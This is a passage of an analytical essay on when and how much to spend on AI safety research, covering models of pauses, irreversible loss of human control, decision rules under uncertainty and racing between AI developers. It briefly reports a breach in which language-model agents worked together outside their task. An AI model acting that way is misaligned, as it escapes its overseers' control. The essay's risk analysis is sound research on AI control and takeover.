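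Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. In their median estimates, advanced AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following five decades, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late case. But the ratio ranges from 0.12, using the estimates least favourable to work on the early case, to 153, using the most favourable.

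In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work, so raising the total done so far by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. With the medians, preparation for the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as preparation for the early case. He expects the truth to lie between the two models and leans weakly towards more work on early arrival.

He also suspects that people neglect the early case because they don't want to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1 percent chance will probably hear afterwards that the chance was always close to zero.

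Another comment on Ord's essay raises a good objection to giving early researchers special credit. If they solve the easy problems, later researchers are left with harder ones, and the total achievement may be no greater. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's first model, in which the value of extra work depends on the total amount of work, not on who does it first. The case where AI arrives early deserves more attention because fewer people will have time to add to that total.

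### The case for leaving it until later

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most AI safety research comes too soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he compares it to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He says it makes sense to build a research field only shortly before people need it. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that knowing in detail how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it. Money invested now instead of spent would also pay for more analysis later.

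The argument for waiting is strong when the danger is far away. Suppose a funder can earn 4 percent a year after inflation. In ten years, each dollar saved today will buy 1.48 dollars' worth of research. If only half of today's research would still apply by then, the funder gets about three times as much useful knowledge by waiting. If better tools also double what a researcher can do, the funder gets about six times as much.

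Hanson accepts that people must prepare in advance for an AI that could appear suddenly and without warning. Even a half-percent chance of this each year, which implies an average wait of 200 years, would justify doing something. But he expects gradual progress, because most innovation consists of many small steps, and he thinks problems will become apparent while people can still respond.

Hanson's objection to building a field also rested on his belief in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If the wait is much shorter, the same reasoning supports building the field now. He wanted researchers to see concrete systems before designing controls, and in 2022 he wrote that none seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave researchers a concrete case of agents working together outside their task. Someone who agrees with Hanson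 about when to start could reasonably conclude that it is time to do so. The breach also gives some support to his view that earlier work was premature, since nobody in 2014 could have tested defences against hundreds of language-model agents.

Money saved for later research may be lost before it is spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a Center on Long-Term Risk report that favours spending more now, lists the FTX Foundation among the crucial funders of work on AI risk. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

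### Work that money can't speed up

The calculation of returns on savings assumes that a funder can buy research whenever it is needed, but some of the work takes years whatever the budget. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, who can supervise enough newcomers for it to grow by 30 percent a year. If it starts growing now, it will do 1,276 researcher-years of work over the next six years and have 371 researchers in the sixth. If growth starts three years later, it will do only 699 researcher-years of work and have 169 researchers in the sixth year. Extra money in year five can raise salaries, but it can't produce supervisors with five years' experience. (These figures are only illustrative.)

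An organisation with trained staff can also respond faster to an incident. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach about six weeks after the attack. A group that began hiring after the attack would have struggled to publish that quickly.

Training people early has drawbacks too. They may spend years on a method that doesn't work and then defend it because their careers depend on it. Ord warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Hanson worries that years of public warnings about a distant danger will teach people to ignore warnings when the danger is close.

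AI could also weaken the case for training many people. If AI systems can do most safety research, computing power may limit progress more than the number of trained researchers does. People would still have to judge whether the results were right, particularly if they did not trust the systems that produced them. The field might then need a few hundred people who can check research instead of several thousand who can do it. Good checkers also take years to train, so there is still a case for starting early, but with a smaller programme.

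### How much to spend in total

When to spend on AI safety research depends partly on how much to spend. The economist Charles Jones addresses the amount in a 2025 working paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should pay for safety research.

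A simple version of the problem shows what the answer depends on. A funder should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Suppose the danger has probability p and would cause a loss D, and each doubling of research lowers the chance of suffering that loss by g. The best total is then

x = pDg / ln 2.

With the worked example's probability of 0.2 and loss of 100, and a g of 10 percentage points, x is about 2.9. If g is 5 points, it is about 1.4. Someone who puts the danger at 0.12 percent, like the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, should spend only 0.017 even with the higher g. The sceptic and a worried expert at 20 percent would disagree about the budget by a factor of about 170. (The formula works only for moderate budgets, since research can't lower the chance of a loss below zero.)

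In this calculation, a government should spend less on research when the research is unproductive. But a government that has promised to keep the danger below a fixed level can't cut spending this way, because it needs more research or a longer delay.

### Safety gained and danger endured

The calculations so far leave out any danger from existing AI systems while research catches up. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compare the safety gained by waiting with the danger of the wait itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same comparison to one extra month:

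value of the month = mA − w.

A is the total danger still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of research reduces it, and w is the danger of spending that month with the present system.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a total of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

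Gan follows a leading AI lab from the first system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the danger has two sources. State hazard comes from operating a system at a given capability level, so it accumulates with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan compares them to mountain climbing, where each day at high altitude is dangerous, and so is each stretch of the climb.

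Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Moving at a steady slower pace makes people safer only if they learn enough in the extra time.

The main numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It judged that the whole period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a system of outside risk assessments and limits could lower this chance to about 40 percent. Gan represents that system as a twelve-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, and calculates that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to bring the risk down to 40 percent. Because Gan chose this rate to produce the 40 percent figure, the model doesn't provide independent evidence that a pause would lower the risk that far.

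Twelve months of research reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds only 0.018 because the first system is not very dangerous. The total hazard is therefore 0.511, which gives a probability of 40 percent.

At the start, pausing for an extra month of research reduces hazard by a net 0.117. This benefit shrinks as the systems become more dangerous and turns negative at month 15.9. At that point, a month of research would avoid about 0.08 in hazard, but operating the current system for that month would add the same amount, because it is about 35 times as dangerous to operate as the first one. About two thirds of the total danger still lies ahead, so a lab could realise that it is in serious danger only when a pause would no longer help.

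The exact date when pausing stops helping depends on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the lab moves the computing power from capability research into safety research, but only until month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

### Learn, then replay

Gan next considers a regulator who makes two promises. The first is that the monthly hazard will never exceed 0.0492, about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival could overtake the lab if it fell further behind.

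One way to keep both promises is "learn-then-replay". The lab first spends up to a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule, up to a year late. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. After a year's delay, capability research that would have needed half of the lab's computing power needs only an eighth, and the lab can use the rest for more safety research. Unlike an adaptive speed limit, this plan does not change as evidence about the danger arrives.

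The plan's success depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the promised ceiling, so research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. A lab that puts all its computing power into safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

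The learn-then-replay plan works only if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level, because the lab also has to develop stronger systems and each step adds hazard. Gan can't determine whether another plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the same plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Under that assumption, a version with only 7.5 months of learning at the start leaves an 8 percent chance, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of services over five years.

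The lower risk comes from the research. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months without doing the research would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed.

A lab can also do more safety research without delaying anything by taking computing power from customers. In his companion paper, Gan finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the development period. Most of that research should come early, when it can protect more of the later systems and customers lose less by giving up computing power.

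### Weaker research and fading knowledge

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so it is worth seeing what happens if Gan's figure is too high. His equation gives these results for a pause at the start, if the chance at full speed stays at 75 percent:

| Productivity of research, compared with Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
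|---|---|---|
| The same | 40% | 18% |
| Half | 57% | 41% |
| A quarter | 67% | 58% |
| Zero | 76% | 76% |

If research is half as productive as assumed, it takes two years to achieve what was expected in one. If research achieves nothing, the pause makes things slightly worse.

When research is weak, a regulator who enforces the monthly ceiling by slowing the lab down can also make catastrophe more likely. At half the assumed productivity, the lab finishes 25 months late instead of 12. At a quarter, it finishes 52 months late, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. The total risk is higher because the slowdown adds so many months, even though each month is safer than the worst months at full speed.

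Early knowledge may also stop applying as systems change. The lab could pause for one year at the start, move its capability computing power into safety research, and then keep to its original pace. With Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent if all of the knowledge lasts, but about 31 percent if half is lost between the first system and the last. With that loss, learn-then-replay would keep both promises only if research were 7 percent more productive than Gan assumes.

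Fading knowledge gives only a little support to Hanson's case for waiting. If half of the knowledge fades, the best time for the pause moves from the start to month 2.1, with negligible benefit. If research productivity triples as systems improve but no knowledge fades, the best time is still the start. If both happen, the best time moves to month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent instead of 30. The gain is small because a later pause leaves earlier systems less protected and means the lab has a more dangerous system during the pause.

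These results cover 18 months of very fast progress, so they don't refute Hanson's advice, which concerns decades. Over a long wait, money can grow and researchers can see entirely new kinds of system, neither of which Gan's model includes.

Researchers could measure how long safety work stays useful by trying old methods on new systems. For example, they could apply a technique that reduced deception in a 2024 model to each later model and record how much of the benefit remains. Capability tests go out of date quickly, but a method of training or containment might last much longer. Such a study would cost little, and funders could use the results to decide which kinds of research to start early.

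The 75 percent figure is also higher than many other estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. If the one-year pause in the table reduced hazard by the same proportion, it would lower a 25 percent chance to about 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance to about 2 percent. The case for a pause would be weaker, since the pause would prevent less harm at the same cost.

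### Would a year or two help?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps, namely placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Gan reports his argument that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. Amodei also thinks that safety research achieves much more with today's models than it could a few years earlier. (Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude for algebra, code and editing, and says that a human checked all of the output.)

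With the AI Futures Project's numbers, the first year of a pause would be very useful if it came early and the lab used it for safety research. A one-year pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capabilities to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points, or by 60 if the lab then returns to its original pace instead of rushing to catch up. If the lab also stops safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers, the pause lowers the chance by only 12 points, even at the best time. An agreement to slow down that doesn't specify how to use the freed computing power could therefore lose most of the benefit.

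The second year is harder to justify. In the table, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by another 22 percentage points, compared with 35 for the first. The AI Futures Project also thinks a rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Two years would work only if rivals slowed down too, and whether they would depends on competition between developers.

Amodei's claim about productivity is encouraging, but it doesn't specify the share of the danger that research removes each month, which is the figure used in the model. Research could be three times as productive as it was in 2023 and still remove 1 percent a month instead of 8. The claim also fits Ord's and Hanson's view that specific research was poor value when the systems were further away. If productivity keeps rising, there will always be an argument for waiting a little longer, but in Gan's model that argument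 is strong only if early knowledge also fades.

The effect of a pause also depends on how fast the lab moves afterwards. In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then spends less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which is hard to believe when the lab has less time to test each system. Bostrom lists a build-up of computing power among the ways a pause can backfire. A pause agreement could address this by also limiting the pace afterwards.

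A company that paused could also check halfway whether the time was being well spent. At Gan's assumed rate, six months of research should reduce the hazard of later systems by about 40 percent. Nobody can measure that directly, but evaluators could run drills with harmless test agents to see whether the new methods catch more of them than the old ones. If there is hardly any improvement, the company should change its research before it asks for another six months.

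## Unknown probabilities and rival developers

The regulator in Gan's model can quantify each month's danger, and the model represents the lab's rivals as a fixed deadline. Most of the models so far make similar simplifications, assuming that the probabilities are known and that one planner controls the outcome. With AI, people dispute the probabilities, and several companies and governments make the decisions.

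### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that published probabilities of an AI catastrophe don't help governments set priorities, though they accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. A probability can be based on past cases, like an insurer's estimate of car crashes, or on a well-tested theory, like an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid strike. Since neither exists for human extinction by AI, the published probabilities are personal judgements that look like measurements because they are given as numbers.

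A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because rare events happen too seldom to show whose probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. If none happens, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, although the probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

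The estimates also depend on the method. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, far below the contest's range of 7 to 35 percent. Bates warns that averages mislead when several very uncertain probabilities are multiplied. If a catastrophe takes three steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the same beliefs give an average risk of 12.5 percent and an even chance that the true risk is below 1 percent. The average is the right figure for the worked example because expected cost rises in proportion to the probability.

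Climate economists have similar trouble. Pindyck calls the functions that turn warming into lost GDP essentially arbitrary. Economists also dispute the discount rate. At the 1.1 percent that the economist Nicholas Stern favours, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $33 today. At 5 percent, the highest of the three rates the US government used, it counts as 76 cents. Pindyck still recommends early emission cuts as insurance, but he admits that no one can work out how valuable that insurance is, because of the same uncertainties that make it valuable.

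The economist Lars Peter Hansen separates three kinds of uncertainty: risk, where a model supplies the probabilities; ambiguity, where people don't know how much to trust each model; and misspecification, where all the models may be missing something. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object that people present ambiguity and misspecification as risk. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) look for climate policies that are robust to this broader uncertainty and examine when greater concern about it justifies more proactive policy.

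Distrusting the probabilities is not a reason to wait, because estimates too unreliable to justify a restriction are also too unreliable to show that it is unnecessary. In the worked example with R = 70, starting now is cheaper if the probability of danger is above 13.8 percent, so a government that waits is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never states an estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about legitimacy. They say a government that imposes large burdens on people owes them reasons they could accept, and that a disputed guess about the risk isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

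Choosing some policies requires only a rough estimate of the probability of danger. Building capacity at a cost of 2 and then waiting, which left a late loss of 30, is better than waiting unprepared if that probability is above 5 percent, and better than starting at once if it is below a third. People who put the probability at 6 percent and at 30 percent can therefore agree on this policy. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put it at 0.12 percent, would still prefer to wait unprepared.

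### When the worst cases decide

People who agree on the probability of danger may still calculate very different expected losses. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. People have only limited data for estimating how bad warming could get, so their estimates have a fat tail of extreme outcomes. If the harm grows as fast as the probability falls, more extreme cases keep adding to the expected loss.

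The danger in the worked example has a probability of 20 percent. Suppose the loss varies, and is 100 in half of the dangerous cases, 200 in a quarter, 400 in an eighth, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 10 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. To get a finite answer, somebody has to decide how large a loss can be.

| Largest possible loss | Expected loss if the probability halves each time the loss doubles | Expected loss if it falls by three-quarters instead |
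|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 60 | 29.4 |
| About 100,000 | 120 | 30 |
| About 100 million | 220 | 30 |

In Weitzman's version, people can't lose more than everything they have, but the standard utility functions lead to the same difficulty. If γ from the earlier section is 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. Each time consumption halves, this negative number doubles in size, as the losses do in the table.

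Nordhaus and other critics replied that the answer depends on an arbitrary bound, and the table supports them. In the middle column, raising the largest possible loss from 1,600 to about 100,000 doubles the expected loss, although losses above 1,600 have a combined probability of only 0.6 percent. No feasible study could measure how large those losses would be. But a model that leaves out extreme losses also has a bound, usually a low one that the modeller may never have defended.

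In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb (2014) bases the decision on the kind of harm instead. Under this rule, people proposing an action that could cause systemic harm and irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, must show that it is safe. The precautionary principle shouldn't apply to lesser or local harms. This avoids choosing a bound, but people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether ruin is a realistic possibility.

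### Rules that need fewer numbers

Robert Lempert, who worked on the climate comparisons of the 1990s, later developed robust decision-making with colleagues at RAND. Analysts test a proposed policy against many possible futures without first agreeing how likely each one is. They look for the futures in which it fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. People then need to argue only about the probabilities that affect the choice between the remaining policies. In the capacity plan, for example, they need only decide whether the danger's probability lies between 5 percent and a third.

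Minimax regret uses no probabilities at all. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given what actually happened. The rule is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret. These are the figures for the worked example with R = 70:

| Choice | Cost and regret if the danger appears | Cost and regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
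| Start now | 28, regret 0 | 8, regret 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 78, regret 50 | 0, regret 0 | 50 |

The rule favours starting now, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million, so its recommendation depends heavily on which outcomes the analysts include. If they leave out the danger as too far-fetched, waiting has no regret and the rule favours it. If they add an outcome in which there is no danger and the early programme does harm of 60 by blocking a valuable treatment, starting now has a regret of 68, and the rule again favours waiting. Any harm above 42 reverses the choice. A lobbyist could therefore change the recommendation by getting this outcome included, without showing that it is likely.

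The choice between two plans can also depend on what other options are available. Suppose the capacity plan leaves a late loss of 25 instead of 30. If the only other option is starting now, the largest regret is 7 for the capacity plan and 6 for starting now, so the government should start now. Adding the option of waiting unprepared, which nobody would choose, raises the largest regret of starting now to 8, so the government should choose the capacity plan instead.

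Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, also wants planners to be open about what they don't know. He accuses both sides of the climate debate of "incredible certitude", meaning firm predictions based on unsupported assumptions. In Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), he points out that people buy insurance because they can't predict the future. His approach is meant to limit the worst outcomes, counting both the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it.

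The comparison with insurance is a good argument for acting before we are certain of the danger, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Home insurers set premiums using records of thousands of past fires, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Home insurance also pays out however the fire started, whereas a safety measure helps only if it works against the danger that appears.

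Gan applies minimax regret to a regulator who must set the share of computing power for safety research before knowing how well the research works. In his tests, committing early to a constant share loses little, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. So a regulator may be able to set a reasonable budget before the dispute about the productivity of safety research is settled.

### False alarms and missed dangers

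Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses probabilities again but asks less of them. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a harmless technology or allowing a dangerous one. Kaivanto calculates the ratio

(1 − p)/p × (extra cost of a false alarm)/(extra cost of a missed danger).

The regulator should act if the evidence is more than this many times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

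In the worked example with R = 70, a false alarm is 8 units worse than correctly doing nothing, and a missed danger is 50 units worse than an early response. The ratio is therefore 4 × 8/50 = 0.64, which is also the expected waste of 6.4 divided by the expected harm of 10 from being late. Because the ratio is below 1, the government should act even if the evidence points slightly towards safety.

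Kaivanto describes three outcomes as traffic lights. If the ratio is low enough, the regulator should intervene whatever the current tests show, which is a red light. If it is high enough, the regulator should approve the technology whatever they show, which is a green light. In between, the light is amber and the regulator should wait and monitor. The size of the amber range depends on the quality of the evidence, d′, which is the gap between the average test results for dangerous and harmless technologies, in standard deviations. With the cut-off from Kaivanto's illustrations, the ranges are:

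| Quality of the evidence (d′) | Red light if the ratio is below | Green light if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 23 |

Weak evidence leaves little room for waiting here because monitoring would reveal so little, even though people often treat weak evidence as a reason to wait. Good evidence makes compromise easier. If d′ is 1, two people whose ratios are 0.1 and 10 should both accept monitoring. If they distrust the scientists completely, they will act as if d′ were zero, and one will demand a ban while the other demands approval.

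A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time, can keep a technology in the amber range by limiting the damage either mistake can do. Kaivanto thinks this suits particular applications of AI but not general-purpose models. Nobody can list everything people might do with such a model, so nobody can estimate how much damage the two mistakes would do. Kaivanto also expects interest groups to dispute the amount of damage, so the rule moves part of the argument from probabilities to damage.

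### Why better information can hurt

Even evidence of known quality can do harm when several parties decide separately, because each is affected by how the others react to it.

In 1997 Ulph and Maddison modeled two countries that share the atmosphere but may suffer different damage from warming. Learning about the damage never makes the countries worse off on average if they cooperate, but it can if each chooses its emissions independently and bad news for one tends to be good news for the other.

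For example, suppose warming will harm exactly one of two countries, and neither knows which. Each can cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut prevents 8 of damage in any country at risk. A country that doesn't know whether it is at risk expects its own cut to save it 4, so both countries cut, for a combined gain of 16 − 6 = 10. If they learn which country is at risk before deciding, only that one cuts, and the gain falls to 8 − 3 = 5. But suppose instead that warming will harm either both countries or neither, with equal probability. Learning then raises the expected combined gain from 10 to 13, because the countries no longer pay for cuts when neither is at risk.

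Kolstad and Ulph (2008) found that learning generally reduces what climate agreements achieve when countries are free to leave them. One reason is free-riding. Suppose each of 20 countries can make a cut that costs it 1 and brings every country a benefit of either 0.55 or 0.11, with equal probability. A group of countries gains by cutting together only if its size times the benefit exceeds 1. The smallest such group has two members if the benefit is high and ten if it is low, and no other country has a reason to join. If the countries learn the benefit before deciding whether to join, the expected total gain is 16. If they know only the average benefit, 0.33, four countries join and the expected total gain is 22.4. Learning that climate change is worse than expected makes each cut more valuable, but fewer countries join because a smaller group can gain by cutting on its own.

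Evidence that a certain kind of system endangers every company should make restraint easier for AI developers, because it resembles the case in which both countries suffer together. But learning which company is ahead, or which would gain most from continuing, could break up an agreement that the companies accepted while they were unsure.

### Racing and pacing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

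Fudenberg and Koh's second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is more hopeful. It models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can occur at rate λ. Each company's profits rise with its own progress at rate α and fall with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

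If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger, λ, is below this value, racing is worth the danger and pacing can't last. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a company gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so permanent racing can't last. Between these two values, either racing or pacing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If safety research advances at 90 percent of top speed (g = 0.9), the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower levels of danger.

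In the middle range, both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ equivalent to 0.9, in which the leading company considers slowing down until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival will then slow down too, but if the rival will keep racing, it earns the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing at once. The danger and the technology are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on what the companies expect of each other.

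Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same numbers and a constant λ of 0.9, pacing survives if full-speed work during the hidden period would multiply a company's profits by no more than about 3.4. If λ is 0.6, the limit falls to 1.19. Outside checks on unreleased models are most useful when the danger is moderate, because in this model they can't sustain pacing when the danger is lower, and when it is higher pacing can survive any delay in noticing a rival's lead.

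*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason for caution about transparency, because a partial improvement in monitoring could do harm, at least when stopping is final. Companies in the model can't restart once they stop, and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection of a rival's stopping can prevent this, because each company would then rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection makes stopping attractive again.

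Both models assume that the companies know how dangerous their technology is, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. Suppose one company thinks λ is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. With the numbers above, the second company would race even if it were sure that its rival would keep pace with safety. A promise from the first company to do so wouldn't help, but shared evidence about the danger might. The companies also count only their own lost profits, so society would want restraint at lower levels of danger than they would.

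### A pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, covered the change that month.

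A rival can reduce the benefit of a pause, as the worked example shows. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 8 and would prevent an expected loss of 16 if every developer joined. If only one developer pauses and a rival builds the same dangerous system anyway with probability k, the pause prevents an expected loss of 16(1 − k), so it is worthwhile only if k is below 50 percent. If the rival is also less careful, so that its system adds 4 to the expected loss, k has to be below 40 percent. A developer with a long lead can pause with little risk that a rival will build the system before catching up.

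The revision can be read as a realistic response to competition. A careful company that stops alone may give up its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. If Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, dropping it openly was also more honest than keeping it. Amodei's September call to pace the whole industry fits this reading, as does the support it drew from Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

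On the other reading, the revision weakened a commitment just when keeping it might have started to put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, since it needs no promise to do what already suits it. Companies in a close race can nearly always say that a rival is right behind them. The change may also have made rivals expect less restraint from Anthropic, which could be enough to keep everyone racing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

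Both readings have some force, but the condition itself is open to criticism. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain pacing with a reciprocal promise, in which each keeps pace with safety as long as the other does and races if the other breaks away. But if a company has to pause only when it has a significant lead, two careful companies that are level don't have to pause, even if each would gladly do so with the other. A promise to pause whenever named competitors verifiably pause would protect Anthropic from being the only one to stop, and would still apply when the race is close.
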